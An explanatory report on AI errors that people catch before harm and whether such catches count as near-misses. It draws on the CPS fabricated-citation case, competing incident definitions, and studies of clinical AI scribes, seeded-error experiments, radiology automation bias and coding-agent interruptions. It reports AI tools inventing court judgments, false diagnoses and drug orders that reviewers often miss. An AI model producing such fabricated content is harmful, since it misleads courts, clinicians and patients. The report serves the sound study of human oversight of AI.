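# AI errors that people catch before they cause harm, and whether they could be recorded as near-misses

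## What is an intercepted AI error, and when is it a near-miss?

An intercepted AI error is a faulty AI output that a person notices and stops or corrects before it does harm. For example, a doctor might fix a wrong detail in an AI-drafted message to a patient, or a programmer might reject AI-suggested code after seeing that it would fail. Usually they carry on working, and nobody studies the error.

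Aviation, nuclear power and other industries with a longer history of dangerous machinery collect reports of near-misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone or something stopped them or by luck. These reports are useful partly because near-misses are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites one estimate that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so an industry that studies only accidents has much less to learn from.

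An AI error that somebody catches may count as a near-miss, depending on what was wrong with the output and what would have happened if nobody had caught it. The main published definitions differ on which errors qualify.

### Two judgments that did not exist

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes crime in England and Wales and also acts for foreign courts in extradition cases. In written grounds dated 3 June 2025, it opposed two appeals against extradition to Romania. Two of the judgments it cited, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, do not exist. The CPS later accepted that they had probably come from an AI tool, and that the lawyer who reviewed the document had not properly checked it.

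Sweeting (2026) traced the error in a postscript to *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, the High Court judgment that decided the appeals. On 12 June the junior barrister on the CPS's side repeated the two cases in a second document. In September another judge considered the papers and gave the appellants permission to appeal, and nobody noticed the problem then either. The appellants' lawyers later searched the usual legal databases for the two cases and could not find them. They emailed the CPS on 3 February 2026, eight months after the date on the first document and a week before the hearing. The CPS apologised, the hearing went ahead, and Sweeting concluded that the false cases had affected neither the argument nor his decision.

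For a while the record of who had caught the error was wrong. In March the CPS told the court that its own barristers had noticed nothing until the other side complained, and Sweeting repeated this in a draft of his judgment. It then emerged that the junior barrister had also failed to find the two cases and had raised the matter with the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did. The CPS corrected its account on 9 June and apologised a second time. There was an earlier clue in the CPS side's main written argument, dated 2 February, which no longer relied on the two cases. But it didn't explain their absence, so anyone who read only that document would not have known that an error had been caught.

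### What to call each step

An *error* here is an AI output that is false, or unfit for its purpose in a way that matters. The two invented judgments are clear examples.

An *escaped error* is a faulty output that passes a human review unnoticed. The invented judgments escaped the lawyer who reviewed the first document, the junior barrister who copied them, and the court when it considered permission. Lawyers on both sides then caught them in February, which was an *interception*. Because an error can escape one review and be intercepted at a later one, "escaped" always refers to a particular review.

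The terms *correction* and *override* describe what a person does to an output, whether or not anything was wrong with it. A correction changes part of an AI draft and keeps the rest. If the reviewing lawyer had struck out the two citations and filed everything else, that would have been a correction as well as an interception. An override rejects or replaces an AI recommendation or action, as when a pharmacist dismisses a suggested dose or a driver takes control of an automated car.

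These terms differ in how much an observer must know to use them. To call something a correction or an override, the observer only has to see that a person changed something. To call it an interception, the observer also has to know that the output was faulty. To call it a near-miss, the observer must also judge that the fault could have caused harm. Most of the trouble with definitions comes from this last judgment, which is about something that never happened.

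A near-miss can also occur without any interception. When the court considered permission in September, the false citations were on file in support of the CPS. A refusal that relied on invented law could have hurt the appellants. They avoided that harm because the judge allowed the appeals to proceed, not because anyone had spotted the error.

### Was the catch designed or lucky?

Most people who study accidents would want to know why somebody caught the error, because the reason affects whether anyone will catch the next one. A writer on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, reads the CPS case as a near-miss and separates errors that a control stops from errors that somebody happens to notice. On this reading, the recovery in February was welcome, but the earlier stages were not designed to find invented cases, and the absence of harm is not evidence that the process was safe.

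An error is caught by design when an organisation has given someone the job of looking for that kind of error at that point, and the means to find it. One rough test is whether a colleague in that person's place would also have caught it. The CPS had such a check, the lawyer's review before filing, but it failed.

The eventual catch is harder to classify. "Luck" seems too strong, because lawyers normally look up the cases their opponents cite, if only to answer them. But nobody had set up that habit as a safeguard for the CPS's documents, and it took eight months to catch the error. An appellant without a lawyer might never have looked up the cases.

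The difference affects what an organisation should do afterwards. The CPS had senior managers review 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled. They found no similar errors, and the CPS concluded that the risk of a repeat was low. The Apolitical writer calls the response proportionate, but points out that checking one person's files only shows whether that person repeated the mistake, not whether colleagues doing similar work could make it too. That worry was reasonable, because UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* relays a Guardian report of another false citation by the CPS, also probably from an AI summary, in a dispute over the prosecution of a child.

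### Four combinations

Leaving harm aside, an AI output is either right or wrong, and the person who receives it either accepts or changes it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person accepts the output | The person changes or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Correct acceptance | False override |
| The output is wrong | Escaped error | Interception |

A *false override* is an override of a correct output. In a draft, the equivalent is a correction that replaces a true statement with a false one.

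The table simplifies real work. "Accepts" covers both a reviewer who checked every line and one who never opened the document. "Changes" includes an editor who rewrites a sentence for style but leaves the wrong figure in it, and a person who spots a real mistake but replaces it with a different one. For many outputs, such as a summary, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, competent people will disagree about which row applies.

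An *override log*, a stored record of overrides or corrections, covers only the right-hand column. Interceptions and false overrides look the same in the log unless somebody goes back to check whether the reviewer or the AI was right. The log alone is also not enough to calculate the *detection rate*, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, because that calculation needs the escaped errors too.

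### Where three definitions draw the line

If someone has established that an AI output was wrong and that a person stopped it, is that an incident, a hazard or neither?

Many governments borrow definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, and the paper explicitly includes near-misses in this category.

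The "hazard" category also includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a wrong dose that a nurse caught shares a label with a design weakness that has never produced a wrong dose. Near-misses can still be reported under this label. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a 29-item template for both incidents and hazards. But nobody could tell from a count of hazards alone how many were errors that a person had caught.

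The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, counts near-misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. They call harm that has yet to occur or come to light an "issue". One of the database's examples of an issue is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

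An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not normally count. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

It is unclear how this condition applies to human reviewers, because Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows. A doctor who must approve every AI draft before it goes out is arguably part of such a system, and her catch is arguably a safeguard working as intended. Read strictly, the condition would exclude most of the catches that organisations plan for and keep the unexpected ones. That may be sensible for a database of notable failures, but it removes most of the evidence about how often AI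 drafts are wrong.

Wei and Heim have no such condition. They define an incident as an event that either caused harm (a "harm event") or could have but did not (a "near miss"). They reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system itself and "situation" for a hazard exposed to the outside world, and classify both as issues. They add that they do not claim their definition is ready for practical use as it stands.

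| | A flaw, with no event yet | An error caught before harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | Issue | Incident, if something outside the system stopped it | Incident |
| Wei and Heim | Issue (hazard or situation) | Incident (near-miss) | Incident (harm event) |

The word "hazard" therefore includes near-misses in one scheme and excludes them in another. The thresholds also differ. The OECD requires that an event "could plausibly" lead to harm, the AI Incident Database requires that it "could readily" have done so, and Wei and Heim require only that it could have.

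The CPS case fits none of the rows as neatly as one might expect. The database's editors logged it as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1603* names the two appellants and the High Court among the harmed parties, along with "judicial integrity", although the same entry notes that the citations did not affect the appeals. (The guide lets editors use that field for parties who were only nearly harmed.)

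Under the OECD definitions, the case could be read as a hazard or an incident. It looks like a hazard because the false citations changed nothing in court. But Perset and Aranda also count financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. The CPS had to apologise to the court in writing, its managers had to work through 78 files, and a published judgment now describes the mistake. On that reading, the case was an incident, and it was a near-miss only for the appellants. Any usable definition of a near-miss has to specify who avoided harm because the error was caught.

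*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near-miss among the field's unanswered questions. It also reports no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near-misses. Most legal reporting duties begin only when harm has occurred. Older entries in the AI Incident Database suggest that incidents are hard to sort in practice. Coders marked 41 of 100 incidents as having caused harm and 15 as near-misses, and could not tell which the other 44 were.

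Even a catch that fits a definition will rarely reach these collections. The AI Incident Database uses public documents, and the OECD's monitor finds incidents and hazards in news coverage, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. The monitor's operators acknowledge that they probably see only a subset. The CPS error became public because a judge chose to describe it, but journalists are unlikely to learn of an invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing.

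### Three everyday examples

Most corrections are more minor than removing an invented judgment. Suppose an editor changes "utilise" to "use" in an AI-drafted leaflet. The original sentence was accurate and could not have hurt anyone, so all three schemes would exclude it. A log that counted every edit as a caught error would fill up with changes of taste. But some edits that look stylistic do alter the meaning. Changing "may cause drowsiness" to "causes drowsiness", for example, turns a possibility into a certainty.

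Suppose an AI tool drafts a prescription for 50 milligrams of a drug when the patient needs 5, and the doctor corrects the figure before she signs. She has intercepted the error, and in ordinary language this is a near-miss, because a tenfold overdose of many drugs could do serious harm. It is a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definitions and an incident under Wei and Heim's. Under the AI Incident Database's rule it could be either, depending on whether the doctor's signature counts as part of the system.

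Even in this example, the boundary of a near-miss is unclear. If the draft had given 5.5 milligrams, few people would call the correction a near-miss, so someone has to decide at what dose between 5.5 and 50 milligrams the error "could have caused harm". The answer also depends on later safeguards. If a pharmacist would almost certainly have queried the 50, the patient was never very near harm. A reviewer could reasonably record the event anyway, because the pharmacist's check might fail on another day, but the record should then state how many safeguards remained.

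In the last example, the AI system correctly warns that two drugs interact dangerously, but the doctor, who has seen many pointless warnings, dismisses it and prescribes both. This is a false override. If the patient falls ill, the harm is real, but it is doubtful that it counts as an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and here the answer seems to be yes. One could argue that a tool that gives too many false alarms trains people to ignore it and so contributes indirectly to the harm, but that argument needs evidence about the earlier alarms, which this single event does not provide.

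If a pharmacist notices the drug interaction in time, the event is a near-miss, but the error she caught was the doctor's. In an override log, the doctor's click could still look the same as a sensible rejection of bad advice.

### What a catch leaves behind

Whether anyone can sort these cases afterwards depends on what the software and the organisation kept. The Apolitical writer gives the example of Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Police agencies can set it to keep the original AI draft, so that someone can compare it with the officer's final report. Without that draft, the writer notes, a corrected error can be impossible to see in the finished report. A catch can leave several kinds of record, each of them incomplete.

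- The difference between draft and final text shows every word that a person changed. It omits the reason, so a repaired fact and a restyled phrase look alike, and it exists only if somebody kept the draft.
- An override with a reason code (a reason that the person picks from a fixed menu) gives some idea of motive. It omits any reason that the menu's designer did not think of, and it omits whether the person was right.
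- A rejected suggestion, such as a line of code that a programmer declines, shows that the person did not want it. It omits whether the suggestion was wrong or merely unhelpful. Suggestions that the programmer accepts and rewrites ten minutes later don't appear as rejections at all.
- A takeover, in which an operator takes control from an automated system, usually has a precise time attached. It omits what the system would have done next, which is the very thing that decides whether the takeover prevented harm.
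- A deleted output may leave a gap in a sequence or an entry in an activity log. It often omits the content, and without the content nobody can tell a dangerous error from a draft that the person no longer needed.

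## How often do clinicians catch errors in AI drafts?

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note from it. The doctor edits the draft and signs it.

In two recent experiments, clinicians ended up with the right message or answer in only about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Both experiments used simulated work, so the rate in real clinics could be higher or lower. Studies of AI scribes in real clinics can't give the detection rate, because they count what doctors noticed or changed but not what they missed. Experiments can, because the researchers know beforehand which outputs are wrong.

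### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California volunteered to try an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the results but does not name the scribe's maker.

The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own clinics. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the notes. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, and physicians usually did so on the day of the visit. It covered four kinds of error. For each error they found, physicians rated how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

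| Error | What it means | Drafts affected, of 356 | Errors rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out something the physician would have recorded | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The draft contains information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misreports something from the visit, or attributes it to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
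| Bias | The draft includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error that the physician rated 4 or 5. One told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Sixty-eight percent of the drafts got full marks.

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious in studies that checked notes sentence by sentence. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, while the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. But 44% of the hallucinations were bad enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

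The 19 UC Davis drafts are closer to a count of near-misses than most data on AI errors, because someone judged both that each draft was wrong and that the error could have caused harm. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, physicians would have encountered about 400 such drafts in two months.

The true error rate could be higher than the physicians reported, because only they checked the drafts and any error they overlooked is missing from the count. O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions are especially easy to overlook, because the reader has to notice that something isn't there.

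On the other hand, some of the errors may have been matters of preference. The form defined an omission as anything the physician would have included if writing without the AI, and good doctors can disagree about what to include. Each physician also used their own judgment to rate severity.

It is also hard to say how many of these errors the physicians would have caught on an ordinary day. The form listed what to look for, and the physicians had volunteered to check. A doctor who is running late and has no form to fill in may read less closely. The figures describe one product as it was in the summer of 2024, and the rates may differ for the scribes hospitals use now.

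### What the share of edited words measures

The vendor also supplied an automatic measure of editing, which costs the physicians no time at all. It calculates how much of each note the physician kept:

share retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note)

Because of technical problems, Taylor and colleagues measured word edits (additions, deletions and substitutions) for only 960 individual notes. The median physician edit changed 9.0% of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

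The formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose the final note is 400 words long, and consider three edits a physician might have made.

| Edit | Word edits | Share changed | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a dose from "50" to "5" milligrams | 1 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| Add a 12-word sentence about a scan that the draft left out | 12 | 3% | 97% |
| Restyle a paragraph by replacing 60 words | 60 | 15% | 85% |

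The restyling scores 60 times as high as the dose correction, even though only the dose correction prevents harm, in this case a tenfold overdose. A hospital that used this measure to find its worst drafts would look at the restyled note first and would probably never reach the one with the wrong dose.

The formula also gives odd results when a physician shortens a draft. If a physician cuts 500 words to 200, that counts as 300 deletions, so the share retained is 1 − 300/200, or −50%. Cutting is common because many doctors find the drafts too long.

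The pilot's data suggest that heavy editing doesn't always mean a draft had serious errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors (8.3%), yet they gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated. They may have wanted a different kind of note. This is weak evidence, because the pilot included only three of these specialists and the editing data covered only 21 of their notes.

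The average share of words changed varied even more between individual physicians, from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range must come from taste, some from the patients they see, and some perhaps from how carefully they read the drafts.

The unedited notes are just as hard to interpret, because the vendor's figure doesn't distinguish correct drafts from those with errors the physician missed. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes over time for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. That seems worth doing, but the share would also rise if the drafts got better, so someone would still have to read a sample of the notes.

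### How many edits repair facts?

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the edits clinicians made to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient visits at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two unnamed commercial scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Every note in the sample had been edited, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged.

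Software compared each draft with the final text and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. Eight coders then grouped these into 713 passages and labelled what each edit was about. A passage could have several labels.

| What the edit concerned | Share of 713 edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
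| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Swaps between everyday and medical words | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

The labels record the subject of an edit, not whether the draft was wrong, so they don't show that most edits repair facts. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", which replaced a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug with a real one. Another changed "Lexapro" to "escitalopram", the generic name of the same drug. Both edits concern medication, but only the first fixes an error. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail whose omission may or may not have been an error.

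Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so we can't tell from their data what share of edits repaired a false statement. Some edits could even have introduced mistakes. The coders' agreement was only moderate (0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is understandable when one edit can do several things at once.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine about why they edit AI drafts. The interviews took place in January and February 2026, and all the clinicians used a commercial scribe called Abridge.

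- 26 edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read.
- 25 edited to add the precision and detail that their specialty requires.
- 25 edited for billing, for legal protection, or to match the wording to the evidence.
- 17 edited to correct errors of fact, of transcription, or about who said what.

Correcting factual errors was therefore the reason the fewest clinicians gave for editing drafts. This doesn't make it the least important reason, because the researchers counted how many people mentioned each one. A clinician who fixes one wrong drug a month counts the same as one who fixes five a day. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of typical edits, which may have reminded people of reasons they would not have brought up themselves.

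Some of the errors these clinicians caught were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. Both are clear cases of interception, and anyone but the clinician would find the errors hard to recognise because the words were spoken in the room.

Other edits are harder to classify even when the reason is known. One clinician complained that the scribe turned "possibly this" into a definite diagnosis, so restoring the doubt corrects an error. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Both edits make a definite statement more cautious, but the second protects the doctor.

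Newer scribes can use the patient's medical record as well as the conversation, which should prevent some of these errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe a scribe built into the widely used Epic records system at a hospital in Amsterdam. It still made mistakes that a human typist would not. It once replaced the name of the heart drug nebivolol with the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", and it added "continue chemotherapy" to a cardiologist's advice after a patient had mentioned cancer treatment.

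Meijer and de Jong, both cardiologists, give no error rate. Specialists often sign off junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but the two found this unsafe with AI drafts because readers can miss even an absurd error if they have never had to look for that kind before.

### AI replies to patients

Many clinics also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages on online portals. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When health systems offered the drafts to working clinicians, the clinicians ignored most of them. They used 12% of the drafts in one study and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is broader,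 covering 366 studies, of which 35 concern AI-drafted replies. It also reports that clinicians used few of the drafts in real clinics and that nearly all the drafts needed edits.

These numbers don't mean that clinicians caught errors in 80% of the drafts. A doctor may skip a draft because it is too long, because the tone is wrong, or because the message needs only a short reply. She may also not have read it. Hu and colleagues cite a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The samples differ, but most of the drafts clinicians leave unused are probably not dangerous.

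More recent models have not removed the need for editing. Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 portal messages to compare AI drafts with the replies that primary care physicians had written. As Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The models included versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The comparison estimates how much editing a draft would need, but it didn't test whether a busy doctor would spot the inaccurate details.

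### What physicians miss when researchers plant the errors

Human review can remove many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech-recognition software, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But wrong advice in a fluent, well-organised message may be harder to spot than a misheard word, which is often obvious on the page.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* explains:

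- a misspelled medication name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that ignored urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

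For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians, or at most nine, sent it without edits. Since at least 13 missed the error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the message and left the error in. A log of edits would show that these physicians had reviewed and changed the draft, which would probably look like evidence that human oversight was working.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to real clinics. The physicians knew that no patient was waiting for the reply, which may have made them less careful. They also had no history with these patients, and a doctor who knows that a child has diabetes might react differently to a message about vomiting. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less watchful when most drafts are fine. If serious errors are rarer in practice, physicians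 could be even less vigilant there. The one-third figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. It also reflects the reviewers more than any particular generation of AI, because the researchers chose which errors to include.

### Wrong advice in radiology

A clinician reviewing a drafted message has to find any mistakes in a finished text. A radiologist with an AI assistant can judge the images herself and use the AI as a second opinion, which might make wrong advice easier to reject.

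The best-known test is an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested score on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up, so the results don't describe any generation of real software.

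Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*) ran a newer test with 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident judged 15 invented breast cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

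| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

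Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced readers in the older study still got more than half of the images wrong after bad advice, while bad advice hardly affected the advanced residents in the newer one. The designs probably explain much of this difference. The residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images, which removes the hardest part of the job. They also saw so much bad advice, and such extreme errors, that they had good reason to distrust it. When the estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it was 1 out of 5. The readers in the older study had learned to rely on the system from ten correct suggestions in a row. That seems closer to working with a product that is usually right, although few hospitals would accept that system's error rate of 12 in 40.

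Either way, the early-stage residents' results are worrying. When a case was malignant and the AI wrongly gave a lower risk, the share of them who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%. Each group had only ten residents, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found a smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. However, the study used a different comparison, measuring the change from participants' own first answers, which they could revise after seeing the AI's feedback. Having already committed to an answer may also have made them harder to sway.

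Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not be enough to make them catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound staff, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning. The review found no comparable experiment in ultrasound, where the operator is still moving the probe when the advice arrives.

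### Citations make wrong answers harder to reject

Some newer assistants cite sources, partly so that users can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians do check. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant based on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers.

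Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and citations from CORA, an AI assistant, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

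The citations may well have misled the physicians, but Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which wrong answers had good-looking citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. The groups are also small (23 and 25 cases), and exam questions leave out most of what a dermatologist knows about a real patient.

The 64.6% figure also overstates how well the physicians caught errors, because it includes only the cases where they already had the right answer. The published counts imply another 44 decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong, and none of those ended with a correct answer. In total, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the final answer was right in 31 of them, or 34%. This is close to Biro and colleagues' result with drafted messages, though that may be a coincidence. In some of the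 other 61 cases, the physician may also have rejected CORA's answer but settled on a different wrong one.

The same counts show how often physicians rejected good advice. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and in 61 of these the physician still finished with a wrong answer. There were about twice as many of these false overrides as successful rejections of a wrong answer. CORA was right in most cases, so physicians had many more chances to reject a correct answer than a wrong one.

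Chanda and colleagues could work this out because they had each physician's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinics routinely record the first three. Clinics can do this when a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion. With an AI scribe, the doctor starts from the draft, so there is no first answer to record.

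## What has been counted in software, courts, newsrooms and public services?

Outside medicine, there is more data on how often people reject AI output than on how often they are right to. Most of it comes from software, where coding tools record interruptions and rejected changes but rarely whether the AI had made a mistake. In law, a public database lists more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI invented, but it leaves out anything lawyers removed before filing. The most informative public-service study is an old one of a US child-welfare hotline, where a fault produced wrong risk scores, which let researchers compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores.

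### Interrupting a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. A turn is one request and the work that follows it. The programmer can interrupt a turn at any point.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. But experienced users also checked fewer steps. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%.

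A high interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent makes many mistakes, or that the user catches more of them. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The five most common reasons it lists cover 68% of them.

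| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first category clearly includes interceptions, and it also includes cases where users supplied a fact the agent could not have known. The last three, 19% in total, may not involve any fault in the AI's work. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the sessions to check Claude's sorting, though they tested their methods on internal data where they could.

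Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is what one would expect if the agent was making fewer mistakes, but Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Objections that come after the work

Users of coding agents mostly object after the agent has finished its turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A log of interruptions alone would therefore miss about nine in ten objections.

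An AI model classified the messages after the researchers compared several models with human experts. The classification covers what the user did, not whether the agent was wrong. The agent has probably made a mistake if a user reports that the program crashes, but probably not if the user asks for a blue button instead of a green one, unless the original request specified blue.

Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the details. Expert nitpickers may be fixing errors, enforcing their own taste, or both. "Mind changers", who redirect the work partway through, were much rarer, at 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that changes of plan explain only a small part of the pushback, although a user can change one requirement without redirecting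 the whole session. Users can also push back often and still get a good result, as 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success.

Baumann and colleagues also found that only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote survived into a commit, which is a saved version of the project. People deleted another 29.8% before committing. Some of that code must have been faulty, but programmers also delete experiments that worked and features they no longer want.

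In the same data, users who kept more of the agent's code also let more apparent security weaknesses through, which may be a sign of more escaped errors. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of the agent's output, compared with 55.9% when the person and the agent both contributed. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones.

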